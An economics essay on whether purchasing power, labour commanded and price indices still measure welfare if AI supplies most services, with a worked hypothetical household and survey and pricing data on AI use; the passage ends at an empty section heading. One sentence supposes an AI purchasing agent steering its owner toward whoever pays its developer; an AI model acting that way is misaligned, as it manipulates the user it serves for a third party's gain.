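# Does purchasing power still measure human welfare when AI does most of the work?

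## When purchasing power measures welfare

Purchasing power is what a person's income and wealth can buy at current prices. Welfare is the wider idea of how well a person's life goes. Economists usually judge how well off people are by their purchasing power, and a government that announces rising living standards normally means that average purchasing power has gone up. The survey *Beyond GDP* describes a long tradition in economic theory of relating a society's welfare to the value of its total income or consumption, then covers alternatives such as happiness studies and the Human Development Index.

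The habit of measuring welfare by purchasing power developed in economies where people did most of the work and most households lived on wages. AI systems may change both facts. If they supplied most productive services, from bookkeeping to house repairs, many services could become very cheap while wages fell and building land stayed as scarce as before. Whether purchasing power would still be a sound guide to welfare then depends on why it is a fair guide now.

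### Income, prices and equivalent income

Money income is the number of dollars a person receives over a period, usually a year, from wages, dividends, pensions, benefits and so on. The figure means little until one knows the prices the person faces. Economists therefore use a price index, a single number for how much the cost of living has changed between two dates. An index of 1.10 means that living costs have risen by 10%. Dividing money income by the index gives real income, which is purchasing power expressed in the dollars of the earlier date. Someone whose pay and living costs both rise by 10% can buy what they could before. (Adam Smith preferred to divide by the wage, which gives the hours of human work that a sum of money can hire.)

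A price index combines thousands of prices into one number, so statisticians must decide how much weight to give each price. The choice makes little difference when most prices rise at similar rates, but when some prices collapse and others double, two standard index formulas can give very different results for the same household.

Equivalent income avoids part of this problem by starting from the person's own preferences. It is the least a person would have to spend at the old prices p₀ to reach the satisfaction level u₁ that they get from today's income m₁ at today's prices p₁. If there were only one good to buy and its price halved, a person whose money income stayed the same would have an equivalent income of twice that amount. With many goods, equivalent income depends on the person's tastes, and above all on how readily they switch to whatever has become cheap.

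Economists also call this measure money-metric utility and often use it. Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe say it is standard practice to evaluate a policy reform by the change in this measure, using prices from before or after the reform as the reference. They also explain the strongest objection to adding up the results across people, which Blackorby and Donaldson published in 1988. An extra dollar can raise the measure by more for a rich person than for a poor one. A formula that combines everyone's scores may then count a transfer from rich to poor as a loss, even if its designer meant it to favour equality. The objection is much weaker when an economist compares the same household at two dates.

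*Equivalent income* (Fleurbaey 2016) applies the same idea to things without prices. A person's equivalent income is the income that would give them their current satisfaction if their health, household size and environment were at fixed reference levels. If a person in poor health would give up a lot of income to be well, their equivalent income is far below their money income.

All these measures are based on the view that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, so a person's life goes better when they get more of what they want. Other accounts define welfare in terms of capabilities (what a person is able to do and be) or experienced well-being (how life feels to them). A measure that works well on one account can work badly on another, but the case for purchasing power is easiest to state in terms of preferences.

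### Why a larger budget normally helps

Suppose a person's income rises while prices stay the same. They can still afford every basket of goods they could afford before, along with some they couldn't. If they choose the basket they like best, they end up at least as well off, because they could have bought the old basket again. If they still want more of anything, they end up better off.

This argument is attractive because an economist can apply it without knowing what a person enjoys. It also holds after some price changes. If the person's new income still covers the old basket of goods at the new prices, the person is at least as well off as before.

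The argument doesn't work in reverse, though. Someone who can no longer afford the old basket may be worse off, or may do better with a different basket of things that have become cheap. To tell which, we need to know something about the person's preferences or trust a price index to approximate them. The argument also doesn't rank two people with different tastes, since one may want the basket that the other would refuse.

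A rise in measured purchasing power counts as a rise in welfare only if several assumptions hold.

1. The price index is right. If it understates the rise in the cost of living, a household can look richer on paper while its real choices shrink.
2. The goods that matter can still be bought. A larger budget helps only with what is for sale, and more money chasing a fixed number of homes in one city leaves the number of homes where it was.
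3. The income reaches the person. National income per head can double while a particular household receives less.
4. Purchases reflect what the person wants. The argument assumed that people pick what they like best, and deception, addiction or a badly chosen agent can break that assumption.
5. The claim is honoured. Money, shares and pension rights are claims on what other people and organisations produce, and they are worth something only while courts, governments and sellers respect them.
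6. Nothing important lies outside the market. A pay rise that comes with a ruined friendship or dirty air can leave someone worse off, and no receipt will record the loss.

The shift to AI supply of services itself strains all six, some more directly than others. Very cheap AI services (services that AI systems and robots produce with little or no human work) would push the prices of different goods and services far apart, the situation price indices handle worst. Households would have more money left to bid for land, and AI systems would need energy and sites, so scarce goods could become more expensive. Cheap machine work would also compete with human work, and wages are how most people now get their income.

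Whether purchases would still reflect what people want depends more on design and regulation. An AI buyer, meaning an AI agent that chooses or pays for things on a person's behalf, might serve its owner very well or steer them towards whoever pays its developer. Whether owners and pensioners could still enforce their claims depends largely on law and politics. Purchasing power has always missed some of what lies outside the market, but a society that stopped needing human work would also lose whatever people get from their jobs besides pay. Any of the six conditions can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test.

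### How much work AI does now

All this would matter most in an economy that is still hypothetical. In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham imagines AI that can do every task any human can do, including esoteric skills and, through robots, physical work. Full automation is a slightly narrower assumption, that machines can perform every task humans are paid to do. The American economy of 2026 is a long way from full automation.

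The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed American adults in a nationally representative survey used generative AI for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2% of them, which averages a little under an hour per 40-hour week across the whole workforce. The savings are users' own estimates of how many additional hours they would have needed to complete the same work without AI, as Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. The figure therefore leaves out work that nobody would have attempted without AI.

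The averages hide large differences in how much workers use AI and how much time it saves them. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers did not use AI for work even once a month. The 9% who reported saving at least eight hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current adoption "widespread but shallow". In a July version of the paper, they report that in 80% of occupations and 40% of job tasks, at least one worker in five uses generative AI, though in most of these fewer than half do. Peter McCrory (2026), head of economics at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that AI does not systematically handle all the tasks in any job. Given his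 position, he has no obvious reason to understate what AI can do.

Measures of how much work AI could do if employers let it are rising faster than measures of how much it does. The Remote Labor Index is a test built from real freelance jobs, such as product design, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count it as a success if a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out and that, less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%. Automated judging gave much higher scores than human judging, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects instead of 6.25%. The test also leaves out much of the economy, including physical labour, work that requires direct contact with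 clients and work that takes a long time to evaluate (Scale AI, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 2025).

Newer models have done better on office work but still fall short of the standard expected of an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research institute, do regularly, and marked the work by the institute's standards for its staff. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Someone still has to notice what is missing and supply it, so that score falls some way short of replacing 65% of the staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the successors to both, and none met the employee standard.

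Anthropic's offices may have come as close as any workplace to an economy where AI does most of the work. According to a company report quoted in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents there worked more hours than humans for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees.

Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the company calculates that ratio by assuming a 40-hour week for each person and adding up the running time of every agent and sub-agent, including those working simultaneously on one person's project. An agent-hour need not contain as much work as a human hour, and six times the hours does not mean six times the value. About 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person's next instruction.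 According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, the report also cautions that other employers cannot copy many of the company's practices.

### An example household

The numbers for this hypothetical household are illustrative, not forecasts. At the start, its members work a combined 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour and earn $60,000. They spend all of it: $30,000 on services that AI can supply, $18,000 on housing and energy, and $12,000 on services from people.

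AI systems then take over most productive work, and the three groups of prices diverge. Services that AI can supply fall to a tenth of their old price. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, gives a reason to expect some fall: AI is a form of "synthetic labor" that its owners can copy almost instantly and run without rest, at a low cost for each extra unit of work. Housing and energy double in price. Cunningham lists land, energy and minerals as the inputs that must eventually limit growth even when machine labour is abundant, and the household has to compete for the first two. Services from people halve in price, along with the hourly wage, which drops to $15.

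The household can still sell some work, because some customers want a human to serve them. It earns $6,000 by working 400 hours at $15 an hour. It receives another $18,000 from dividends (a share of company profits) and transfers (payments from the government), for a total of $24,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of paid work | 2,000 | 400 |
| Hourly wage | $30 | $15 |
| Income from wages | $60,000 | $6,000 |
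| Income from dividends and transfers | $0 | $18,000 |
| **Total money income** | **$60,000** | **$24,000** |
| Price of services AI can supply | 1 | 0.1 |
| Price of housing and energy | 1 | 2 |
| Price of services from people | 1 | 0.5 |

In a variant of the example, prices change in the same way but the household's income stays at $60,000, from any mix of wages, dividends and transfers. Comparing the variant with the starting point shows the effect of the new prices, and comparing it with the main case shows the effect of losing $36,000 of income.

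## Measuring income by the human labour it can command

The example household's money income falls by 60%, from $60,000 to $24,000. If we divide each income by the hourly wage at the time, the loss looks much smaller. At $30 an hour the first income could hire 2,000 hours of human work. At $15 an hour the second can hire 1,600, which is a fall of 20%. These figures are the household's labour commanded, Adam Smith's measure of how rich a person is:

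labour commanded = income ÷ hourly wage

The calculation needs no basket of goods or price index, which is attractive when some prices collapse and others double. Its value as a measure of how well off the household is depends on why an hour of someone else's work should count as wealth.

### Smith's argument

Smith, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), begins Chapter 5 of Book I by saying that people are rich or poor according to how much they can afford of the necessities, conveniences and amusements of life. Most economists today would accept that definition. But once people specialise, their own work supplies only a small part of what they use, and other people's work supplies the rest. Smith concludes that people are rich or poor according to how much of other people's work they can command.

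He argues that labour is the real price of things because a person who wants something must bear "the toil and trouble of acquiring it". Its worth to an owner who would rather exchange it is the toil it can save them and impose on other people. Money saves its owner toil because it buys things that other people toiled to make.

Smith narrows Thomas Hobbes's claim that wealth is power. A fortune may help its owner gain political or military power, but does not bring either by itself. It directly gives only the power of purchasing, which Smith describes as command over other people's labour or, "what is the same thing", over the produce of their labour. Treating the two as the same was a reasonable approximation in 1776, when most of what people could buy was the product of somebody's work. It is much less reasonable if machines make most of what is for sale.

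Smith preferred labour to silver or corn because a measure should not itself change. During the sixteenth century, the American mines cut the value of gold and silver in Europe to about a third of its earlier level. In an hour of labour, he argued, a worker in ordinary health always gives up the same "portion of his ease, his liberty, and his happiness". On this view, if an hour of labour buys more bread than it used to, bread has become cheaper and the value of labour has not changed. Smith knew that an hour of hard work may contain more labour than two easy ones. He thought bargaining in the market adjusted for this roughly, but well enough for everyday business.

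The measure had a practical use in long contracts. An Elizabethan law required colleges to set a third of the rent on their leases in corn. By the eighteenth century, that third was commonly worth nearly twice as much as the other two-thirds. Smith thought this happened because corn fed the labourer, so a given quantity of it hired roughly the same amount of work over the centuries.

### Labour commanded and labour embodied

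Labour commanded is easily confused with labour embodied, the work that went into making a thing. An article in Money magazine on the richest people of all time attributes to Smith the view that an item is worth the total labour that goes into making it. Smith did hold something like this view about a society without landlords or employers. If hunters need twice as long to kill a beaver as a deer, he wrote, one beaver should exchange for two deer.

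*A Statistical Equilibrium Approach to Adam Smith's Labor Theory of Value* (Scharfenaker, Theodosio and Foley, 2024) models such a society mathematically. Its members produce either corn or sugar, own their tools and can change trades. When too many grow corn, its price drops and some move to sugar. Relative prices never settle, but they fluctuate around the ratio of the labour each good requires, so a good commands about as much labour as it embodies.

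A product commands more labour than it embodies when its price includes profit. Malthus, in *The Measure of Value Stated and Illustrated* (1823), gives the example of a product that takes 100 days of work at two shillings a day, or £10 in wages. If it takes a year to reach the market and the usual profit is 20%, it sells for £12, enough to hire 120 days of labour at the same wage.

Machinery widens the gap between the labour a product can command and the labour that went into it. In another of Malthus's examples, a product uses up £300 worth of labour, including the year's wear on a machine, but sells for £760 because the owner expects 20% on all the capital tied up in it. That price is enough to hire about two and a half times the labour that went into the product. AI services could widen the gap much further. One that sells for $3 in the example economy might embody a few seconds of human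 work, but $3 would still be enough to hire someone for 12 minutes. Smith measured even the rent of land, which no human made, by the labour it could command.

Under full automation, then, labour embodied would be close to zero for most goods, however plentiful they were. Labour commanded could at least still be calculated, provided that some people were working for a wage.

### Ricardo's objection

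In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo liked Smith's first definition of riches but rejected the second, which measures them by the labour they can purchase. He imagines that velvet comes to need much less labour and falls to half its price. A buyer can now have twice as much velvet and is richer, but the doubled quantity would hire no more labour than the original did, because each yard exchanges for half as much labour.

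The objection is stronger for AI services whose price falls by 90%. Someone whose income and hourly wage stayed the same could buy ten times as many of these services, but the amount of labour their income could command wouldn't change.

Ricardo also describes a corn mill that ten men turn by hand until wind or water power replaces them. The price of flour falls, and society is richer by whatever the ten men can now produce instead. He assumes there is other work for them to do. Under full automation, a machine could do their next job too, so they could charge no more for what they produced than the price of the machine's output. Cheaper flour would still benefit everyone who could pay for it, but the ten men might not be able to.

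Ricardo also objects in his opening chapter that labour is as variable a standard as gold or corn. If a worker's shoes and clothing took a quarter as much labour to make as before, their price would probably fall by 75%. But the worker would not end up with four coats instead of one, because competition and a growing population would soon pull wages down towards the new cost of living. The population part of this argument has held up poorly, but wages can fall for other reasons. In the example economy, competition from machines halves them.

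Ricardo imagines a labourer whose weekly pay drops from ten shillings to eight, while food becomes so cheap that the eight shillings buy more than the ten did. On Smith's account, labour has kept its value and goods have lost value. Ricardo finds it more natural to say that both labour and goods have become cheaper. Which account we use determines whether someone who holds money while wages fall has become richer.

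### Malthus's defence

In an 1814 pamphlet, which Marx quotes in *Theories of Surplus Value*, Malthus denied that labour or any other commodity could accurately measure value. By 1823 he had come to agree with Smith that labour could, though he defended the measure on narrower grounds than Smith had.

Malthus agreed that a measure of general purchasing power would be very useful, because it would allow wages and revenues to be compared across all countries and periods. He thought no single object could provide one, since the prices of a great many other things would have to stay constant. But he thought labour could measure the return that producers need to keep producing. A manufacturer whose revenue can buy as much cloth as last year may still have to close if it can't pay for the labour to make the next batch and leave a profit.

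Malthus also tried to prove that the value of labour is constant. Suppose that workers earn 10 quarters of corn each (a quarter was a measure of volume) and that a harvest comes to 100 quarters. If seven men can grow it, the profit is about 43%, and seven men's labour plus 43% is ten men's labour. If growing it takes nine men, the profit is about 11%, and nine plus 11% is again ten. The argument is circular, because the total is always ten once we assume that each man earns a tenth of the harvest.

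Labour commanded is seriously flawed as a measure of living standards because a year's wage always hires a year of similar work, whether the worker is hungry or comfortable. A full-time worker in the example economy first earns $60,000 for 2,000 hours, which hires 2,000 hours of similar work. After the wage halves, the worker earns $30,000, which still hires 2,000 hours.

Malthus's stronger argument, about what producers pay for, holds only while they pay mainly for human work. He accepted that if capitalists' outlays consisted of cloth, one could measure value in cloth. A fully automated firm would pay for chips, electricity and land rather than human work.

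### How falling wages inflate the measure

An owner with $1 million could hire about 33,300 hours of work at $30 an hour. After the wage falls to $15, the same $1 million hires about 66,700 hours. The owner has no more money than before, and that money buys half as much housing and energy. Labour commanded has doubled only because other people's work has become cheaper. It also doubles in the variant where the household keeps its $60,000, from 2,000 hours to 4,000. In the main case, the household's income falls slightly faster than the wage, so it can command less labour.

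Comparisons between real fortunes show the same effect. The Globalist's *Who Was the Richest Person Ever?* (2011), taken from a book by the economist Branko Milanovic, applies Smith's measure to rich men from different periods. It assumes each earned 6% a year on his fortune, then divides that income by the average income in his country. The Roman politician Marcus Crassus could have hired about 32,000 people a year, and John D. Rockefeller about 116,000 in 1937. Bill Gates, with $50 billion in 2005, could have hired about 75,000 Americans. Carlos Slim, with just over $53 billion a few years later, could have hired about 440,000 Mexicans. The two fortunes were nearly equal in dollars, but Slim's could command almost six times as much labour because Mexican incomes were lower.

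Milanovic divides by average income as a stand-in for the average wage. This makes little difference where most income is pay for work. In an automated economy, however, average income might double while wages halved. A billionaire with a constant fortune would then look poorer when measured against average income but richer when measured against wages, so anyone using the measure would have to divide by an actual wage.

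The hours also don't add up across a whole society. Let Y be national income, w the hourly wage and L the number of hours people work. The labour share s, the part of national income paid for human work, is then wL/Y. Dividing national income by the wage gives

Y/w = L/s

If the labour share is 60%, total income commands about 1.7 hours of labour at the current wage for each hour worked. At a labour share of 10%, it commands ten, most of which do not exist. One owner can hire 66,700 hours at $15 an hour, but if all the owners tried this, they would bid up the wage until they could afford only the hours on offer.

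The measure therefore describes what one buyer can do if everyone else's purchases stay the same. In *Value and Riches*, Meacci argues that Ricardo's criticism of Smith was inaccurate, and that Smith was developing a distinction between the wealth of an individual and the wealth of a society. On that reading, the velvet example is less damaging to Smith, but we still can't use labour commanded to judge whether a whole society has become better off.

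### Toil, power and output

When people did nearly all the work, Smith could reasonably use the amount of labour an income could hire to measure three things, because hiring somebody for an hour saved the buyer some toil, gave the buyer power over that person's time, and produced an hour's worth of output. AI can save the buyer toil and produce output without giving the buyer power over another person's time.

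The labour an income can command does not measure how much toil a household is spared. Someone who pays an AI system $3 to do their accounts avoids a tedious evening, and nobody else has to spend an evening on the job. The toil saved depends on how long the accounts would have taken the buyer, not directly on a human bookkeeper's wage. The example household also does 400 hours of paid work a year instead of 2,000. If its members disliked their jobs, they have escaped a good deal of toil. Labour commanded leaves this out because it divides income by the wage, regardless of how much work it took to earn that income.

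Power over other people is what Milanovic's comparisons come closest to measuring. In ProMarket, he admits that he has "moved the goalposts" from wealth to potential power, and that power doesn't require private wealth. Stalin could command far more labour than Slim without owning a comparable fortune. MeasuringWorth, a website about the value of money in the past, similarly notes that Genghis Khan, as an absolute ruler, could command resources without paying for them.

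Wealth doesn't guarantee power. The Globalist estimates that Mikhail Khodorkovsky's income in 2003 equalled the annual labour of more than a quarter of a million Russians, yet the Russian state jailed him. His case fits Smith's reply to Hobbes that a fortune gives its owner command over labour but not necessarily political power. AI might further weaken the link between wealth and power, because an owner could run a large business with hardly any staff. People who can live on dividends or transfers are also freer to refuse an order, or a job at $15 an hour, than people who need the wage to eat.

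**Command over output** is closest to purchasing power, and it is where Ricardo's velvet example most weakens the labour measure. The household's command over human work falls by a fifth, its command over housing falls much further, and its command over machine output rises, so no single quantity of labour can represent all three changes.

### The wage unit and prices in hours of work

Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), revived the practice of dividing money by wages, for a different purpose. He counted an hour of ordinary work as one labour-unit and weighted other work by its pay, so an hour paid at double the ordinary rate counts as two labour-units. The wage-unit W is the money wage for one labour-unit. If firms employ N labour-units, their wage bill is E = N × W. Dividing a sum of money by W expresses it in wage-units. For the example household,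 the calculation is the same as for labour commanded.

Keynes kept comparisons of living standards out of his analysis of how spending affects employment because he thought they could be meaningful but never precise. He likened them to saying that Queen Victoria was a better queen than Queen Elizabeth but not a happier woman.

Keynes's unit also works best if different workers' relative pay stays fairly stable, and AI could change relative pay quickly. Suppose a lawyer earns twice the ordinary rate until competition from AI brings her down to it. Her hour then counts as one labour-unit instead of two, although she works as well as before. Keynes also treated employment as a fair guide to how much firms produce with the equipment they have. This no longer holds if a firm can expand by running more AI agents.

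One can also turn Smith's measure round and ask how many hours a person must work to pay for a particular thing. This is fairly close to what he meant by toil and trouble, and it has the advantage of treating different goods separately. The household's original purchases of each kind would take these hours to earn:

| What the household originally bought | Hours of work at the old prices and wage | Hours of work at the new prices and wage |
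|---|---|---|
| Services AI can supply | 1,000 | 200 |
| Housing and energy | 600 | 2,400 |
| Services from people | 400 | 400 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **3,000** |

The old standard of housing and energy alone would now take more than a full working year, which is informative and rather alarming for someone who lives on wages. But prices in hours are only meaningful if people can sell the hours. The household can find only 400 hours of paid work, so the 2,400 hours understate how hard it is to afford housing from its earnings. On the other hand, that figure leaves out the $18,000 the household receives without working. A price in hours is a worse measure of what people can afford when they depend less on wages.

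### Hours of AI work and compute as units

If machines do most of the work, we might count machine work instead of human labour. *From Gold and Grain to Petabytes and Petaflops*, an article from the United Nations University, describes petabytes of data and petaflops of computing capacity as the new measures of power. Malthus's argument also suggests using compute, the computing capacity on which AI systems run, because if a firm spends most of its money on compute, its sales must cover next year's compute.

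The choice of unit changes the answer a great deal. In the table below, one unit is the amount of each thing that cost $30 at the start, and each figure assumes the whole sum is spent on that one thing.

| | Human work | AI services | Housing and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example household ($60,000, then $24,000) | 2,000 → 1,600 | 2,000 → 8,000 | 2,000 → 400 |
| Household that keeps $60,000 | 2,000 → 4,000 | 2,000 → 20,000 | 2,000 → 1,000 |
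| Full-time worker ($60,000, then $30,000) | 2,000 → 2,000 | 2,000 → 10,000 | 2,000 → 500 |
| Owner with $1 million | 33,300 → 66,700 | 33,300 → 333,000 | 33,300 → 16,700 |

Everyone in the table can buy more AI services than before, but less housing and energy. Labour commanded is in effect a price index that puts all the weight on human work. Measuring income in units of AI work would put all the weight on machine work, and neither index matches what a household buys.

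An hour of AI work is also hard to define. Anthropic's count of agent-hours, for instance, can rise when more agents share a job, even if they get no more done. Compute is easier to count because a number of calculations is a physical quantity. But better software can do more with the same calculations, so a unit of compute might produce a rough draft one year and a finished report the next. Smith similarly rejected gold and silver as measures of value because their own value keeps changing, which he compared to measuring length with a foot that keeps changing in length.

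One could count finished tasks instead and adjust for their quality. Statisticians already try to do this when they measure output, so it would bring back price indices and their problems.

Money describes another possible measure of wealth, the energy a person can command. This would allow comparisons with periods when today's goods did not exist. Energy at least has a fixed physical unit. But what people get from it depends on their machines, and a household with plenty of energy may still be unable to afford a home.

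For some kinds of work, wages and the price of compute might rise and fall together. If an AI system can do a job as well as a person and customers don't mind which they get, competition should keep the wage near the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. In the example economy, the wage falls by half and the price of AI services falls by 90%. This difference can persist because some customers insist on a human.

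Smith chose labour as his measure because an hour of work requires the worker to give up some ease and liberty. That reason would not apply to any of these units, since a chip can run for an hour without anybody giving up either. The amount of compute a person commands would indicate how much they could get machines to do, and perhaps how well they could compete with other owners of machines. How it relates to their welfare depends on what they want done and whether they can also pay for the things that machines can't make plentiful.

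### Where labour commanded is still useful

Labour commanded is a good measure of how much of other people's time a person can buy. This would matter in an automated economy wherever people want a human being, such as a carer or a live musician. It also gives a simple comparison between owners and workers at one time and place. The $1 million in the example is worth nearly 17 years of full-time wages at the start and just over 33 afterwards, so an owner bidding against a worker for a nurse's time becomes twice as strong a competitor.

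The measure can also show a loss that does not appear in the price of a service. Suppose someone in the example household needs a human carer for four hours a day, or 1,460 hours a year. At the start, this care would take 73% of the household's income. After wages halve, each hour of care costs half as much, but the same care takes 91% of the household's income.

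## Adjusting income for prices when AI makes services cheap

A price index weights the prices of everything a household buys, whereas labour commanded uses only the hourly wage. Prices in the example economy diverge so much that the choice of formula can determine whether the household appears richer or poorer.

### Fixed-basket and Fisher indices

The simplest price index compares the cost of one unchanging basket at two dates. If p₀ and p₁ are the old and new prices of each good, q₀ is the quantity the household used to buy, and Σ means adding up over all goods, then

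fixed-basket index = Σp₁q₀ ÷ Σp₀q₀

The Laspeyres index compares the cost of a household's old basket at new and old prices. The old basket cost $60,000. At the new prices, it costs $45,000, made up of $3,000 for AI services, $36,000 for housing and energy, and $6,000 for services from people. The index is therefore 0.75, a fall of a quarter. But the household's money income has fallen by much more, to $24,000, which buys only 53% of the old basket. Its real income is $32,000 in the old dollars.

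This method leaves no room for switching. The price of housing relative to AI services has risen by a factor of 20, and few people would keep buying the two in their old proportions. The Paasche index instead uses q₁, the quantities the household buys afterwards:

Paasche index = Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₁

The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two:

Fisher index = √(fixed-basket index × Paasche index)

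The Federal Reserve uses the American price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE) for its inflation target. This index is a chained version of the Fisher index, as Barbarino, Diercks and Miran explain in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (2026).

The Fisher index also requires knowing what the household buys at the new prices. Since our household is invented, we assume it keeps spending 50% of its money on AI services, 30% on housing and energy, and 20% on services from people. This new basket costs $24,000 at the new prices and would have cost $133,200 at the old ones, so the Paasche index is 0.18. The Fisher index is then 0.37, and real income is $65,300. That is a gain of 9%, compared with a loss of 47% under the fixed-basket formula.

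### Equivalent income under two sets of tastes

Calculating equivalent income, the old-price budget that would leave the household as satisfied as it is now, requires a precise description of its tastes. Constant spending shares correspond to what economists call Cobb-Douglas preferences, for which

equivalent income = m₁ ÷ (0.1^0.5 × 2^0.3 × 0.5^0.2)

Here m₁ is the new money income, the numbers raised to powers are the new prices relative to the old ones, and the exponents are the spending shares. The bracket comes to 0.339, so $24,000 is equivalent to about $70,800 at the old prices. By this measure the household is 18% better off.

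The household reaches that result by using four times as many AI services and only a fifth of its former housing and energy, such as one heated room instead of five. The formula counts this as an improvement because, with Cobb-Douglas preferences, enough cheap software and tutoring can make up for almost any loss of space or warmth.

Stone-Geary preferences add a minimum quantity that the household must have before it gets any satisfaction from the rest of its spending. Suppose that half of the old housing and energy is a necessity of this kind. It cost $9,000 at the old prices and costs $18,000 at the new ones. For everything beyond the minimum, the household divides its money in constant shares, in this case 10/17 for AI services, 3/17 for housing and energy, and 4/17 for services from people. The price index for this discretionary spending is 0.1^(10/17) × 2^(3/17) × 0.5^(4/17), or 0.248,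 and

equivalent income = 9,000 + (m₁ − 18,000) ÷ 0.248

After paying for the necessity, the household has $6,000 left, worth about $24,200 at the old prices. Adding back the $9,000 gives an equivalent income of about $33,200, a loss of 45%.

| Measure | Income falls to $24,000 | Income stays at $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed basket | $32,000 (−47%) | $80,000 (+33%) |
| Fisher index, constant shares | $65,300 (+9%) | $163,200 (+172%) |
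| Fisher index, half of housing and energy a necessity | $39,000 (−35%) | $149,500 (+149%) |
| Equivalent income, constant shares | $70,800 (+18%) | $177,000 (+195%) |
| Equivalent income, half of housing and energy a necessity | $33,200 (−45%) | $178,500 (+198%) |

If the household keeps its $60,000 income, every row shows a gain. The household must gain whatever its tastes, because its old basket now costs $45,000, leaving $15,000 to spare. The size of the gain is uncertain, but the two versions of equivalent income are within $2,000 of each other. If income falls to $24,000, one version shows the household better off and the other shows it worse off.

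To be as well off at the new prices as it was at the start, the household would need about $20,300 if it always spends the same share of its budget on each good. It would need about $30,600 if half of its housing and energy is a necessity. It has $24,000, so whether it is better or worse off depends on its tastes.

Even a fairly small necessity turns the gain into a loss. With $24,000, the household is worse off once a little under a fifth of the housing and energy it used to consume is a necessity. Poorer families also tend to spend a larger share of their budget on housing and energy, which contradicts the assumption of constant budget shares. The loss is therefore more credible than the gain, but its size depends on a guess about how much housing people need.

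### When spending patterns change with income

To compare two distant dates, official statisticians usually calculate the price change over a short period, update the basket, calculate the next change, and multiply the changes together. An index built this way, such as the PCE index, is called chained. If spending shares stay constant, chaining over small steps almost completely solves the switching problem and gives the example household the correct $70,800.

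Chaining can give badly wrong results when one of the goods is a necessity. Suppose the household's income falls to $24,000 before prices gradually change. During the price change, it spends a large part of its small budget on housing and energy, so their rising price has a heavy weight in the index, and chaining gives a real income of $31,300. If prices instead change while the household still has $60,000, and its income falls afterwards, cheap AI services have most of the weight and the result is $61,600. If income and prices change together at steady rates, the result is $44,500. In all three cases, the household ends up with the same money, prices and tastes, and its equivalent income is $33,200.

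Baqaee and Burstein (2023) analyse this problem in general in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*. They weight each price change by the share of the budget the household would spend on that good if it had its final level of satisfaction throughout. For the example household, this gives $33,200 whatever the order of events. They also estimate that when income or changing tastes shift spending towards slow-growing sectors, the shift reduces welfare about twice as much as standard measures imply.

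Nobody can observe what a household would have bought at an income it didn't have. Jaravel and Lashkari (2024), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, estimate this by comparing households with different incomes at the same date. Their correction implies that the usual measure understates average real consumption in the US in 1955 by 11.5%, with 2019 prices as the reference. The correction would have to handle much faster changes if the price of AI services collapsed and many households lost most of their wages within a few years. It also assumes that a household whose income falls will come to spend like households that already have that income, which may not be true of a family with a mortgage.

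### How fast AI is getting cheaper

In the example, AI services fall to a tenth of their old price. In practice, statisticians have to measure the fall, and estimates for today's AI models differ enormously. Most of the data are the prices that developers charge other businesses per million tokens. A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes.

A matched-model index tracks the price of each model from month to month and averages the changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that by this method, AI prices fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The method misses most of the improvement because developers usually sell a better model at about the same price as the one it surpasses and leave the older model's price unchanged. A buyer who switches to the new model gets more for the same money, but the index records no fall because no individual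 price has changed.

A hedonic index estimates how price depends on quality, then tracks the price of a given level of quality. Zhu uses the equation

log p = α + βθ + δ + error

where p is a model's price per token, θ is its capability and δ is a separate number for each month. The coefficient β shows how much more buyers pay for extra capability, and the change in δ from month to month is the price change at constant capability. Zhu estimates θ from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) and joins it to a set of 21,024 posted prices.

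By this method, prices fell by about 40% a year. The 95% interval is wide, from 10% to 59%, partly because the fall came in a few steps when new models went on sale. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from their growing capability.

Other studies track the lowest price of reaching a fixed level of performance, and find that it falls much faster. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell by a factor of more than ten between April 2023 and March 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the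 price of AI falls by a factor of 13 each year.

At the matched-model rate, a service would take 33 years to fall to a tenth of its price. It would take about four and a half years at Zhu's main hedonic rate, and between 12 and 17 months at the rate Gundlach and colleagues report. These figures are not forecasts, and the studies cover different periods and measure different things. A price index for a whole market has to include buyers who want the best model as well as those content with what the best models could do two years ago. The cheapest-route studies track only the prices available to the second group. Even so, prices for the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level of capability, so the choice of method probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

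### Tokens and completed tasks

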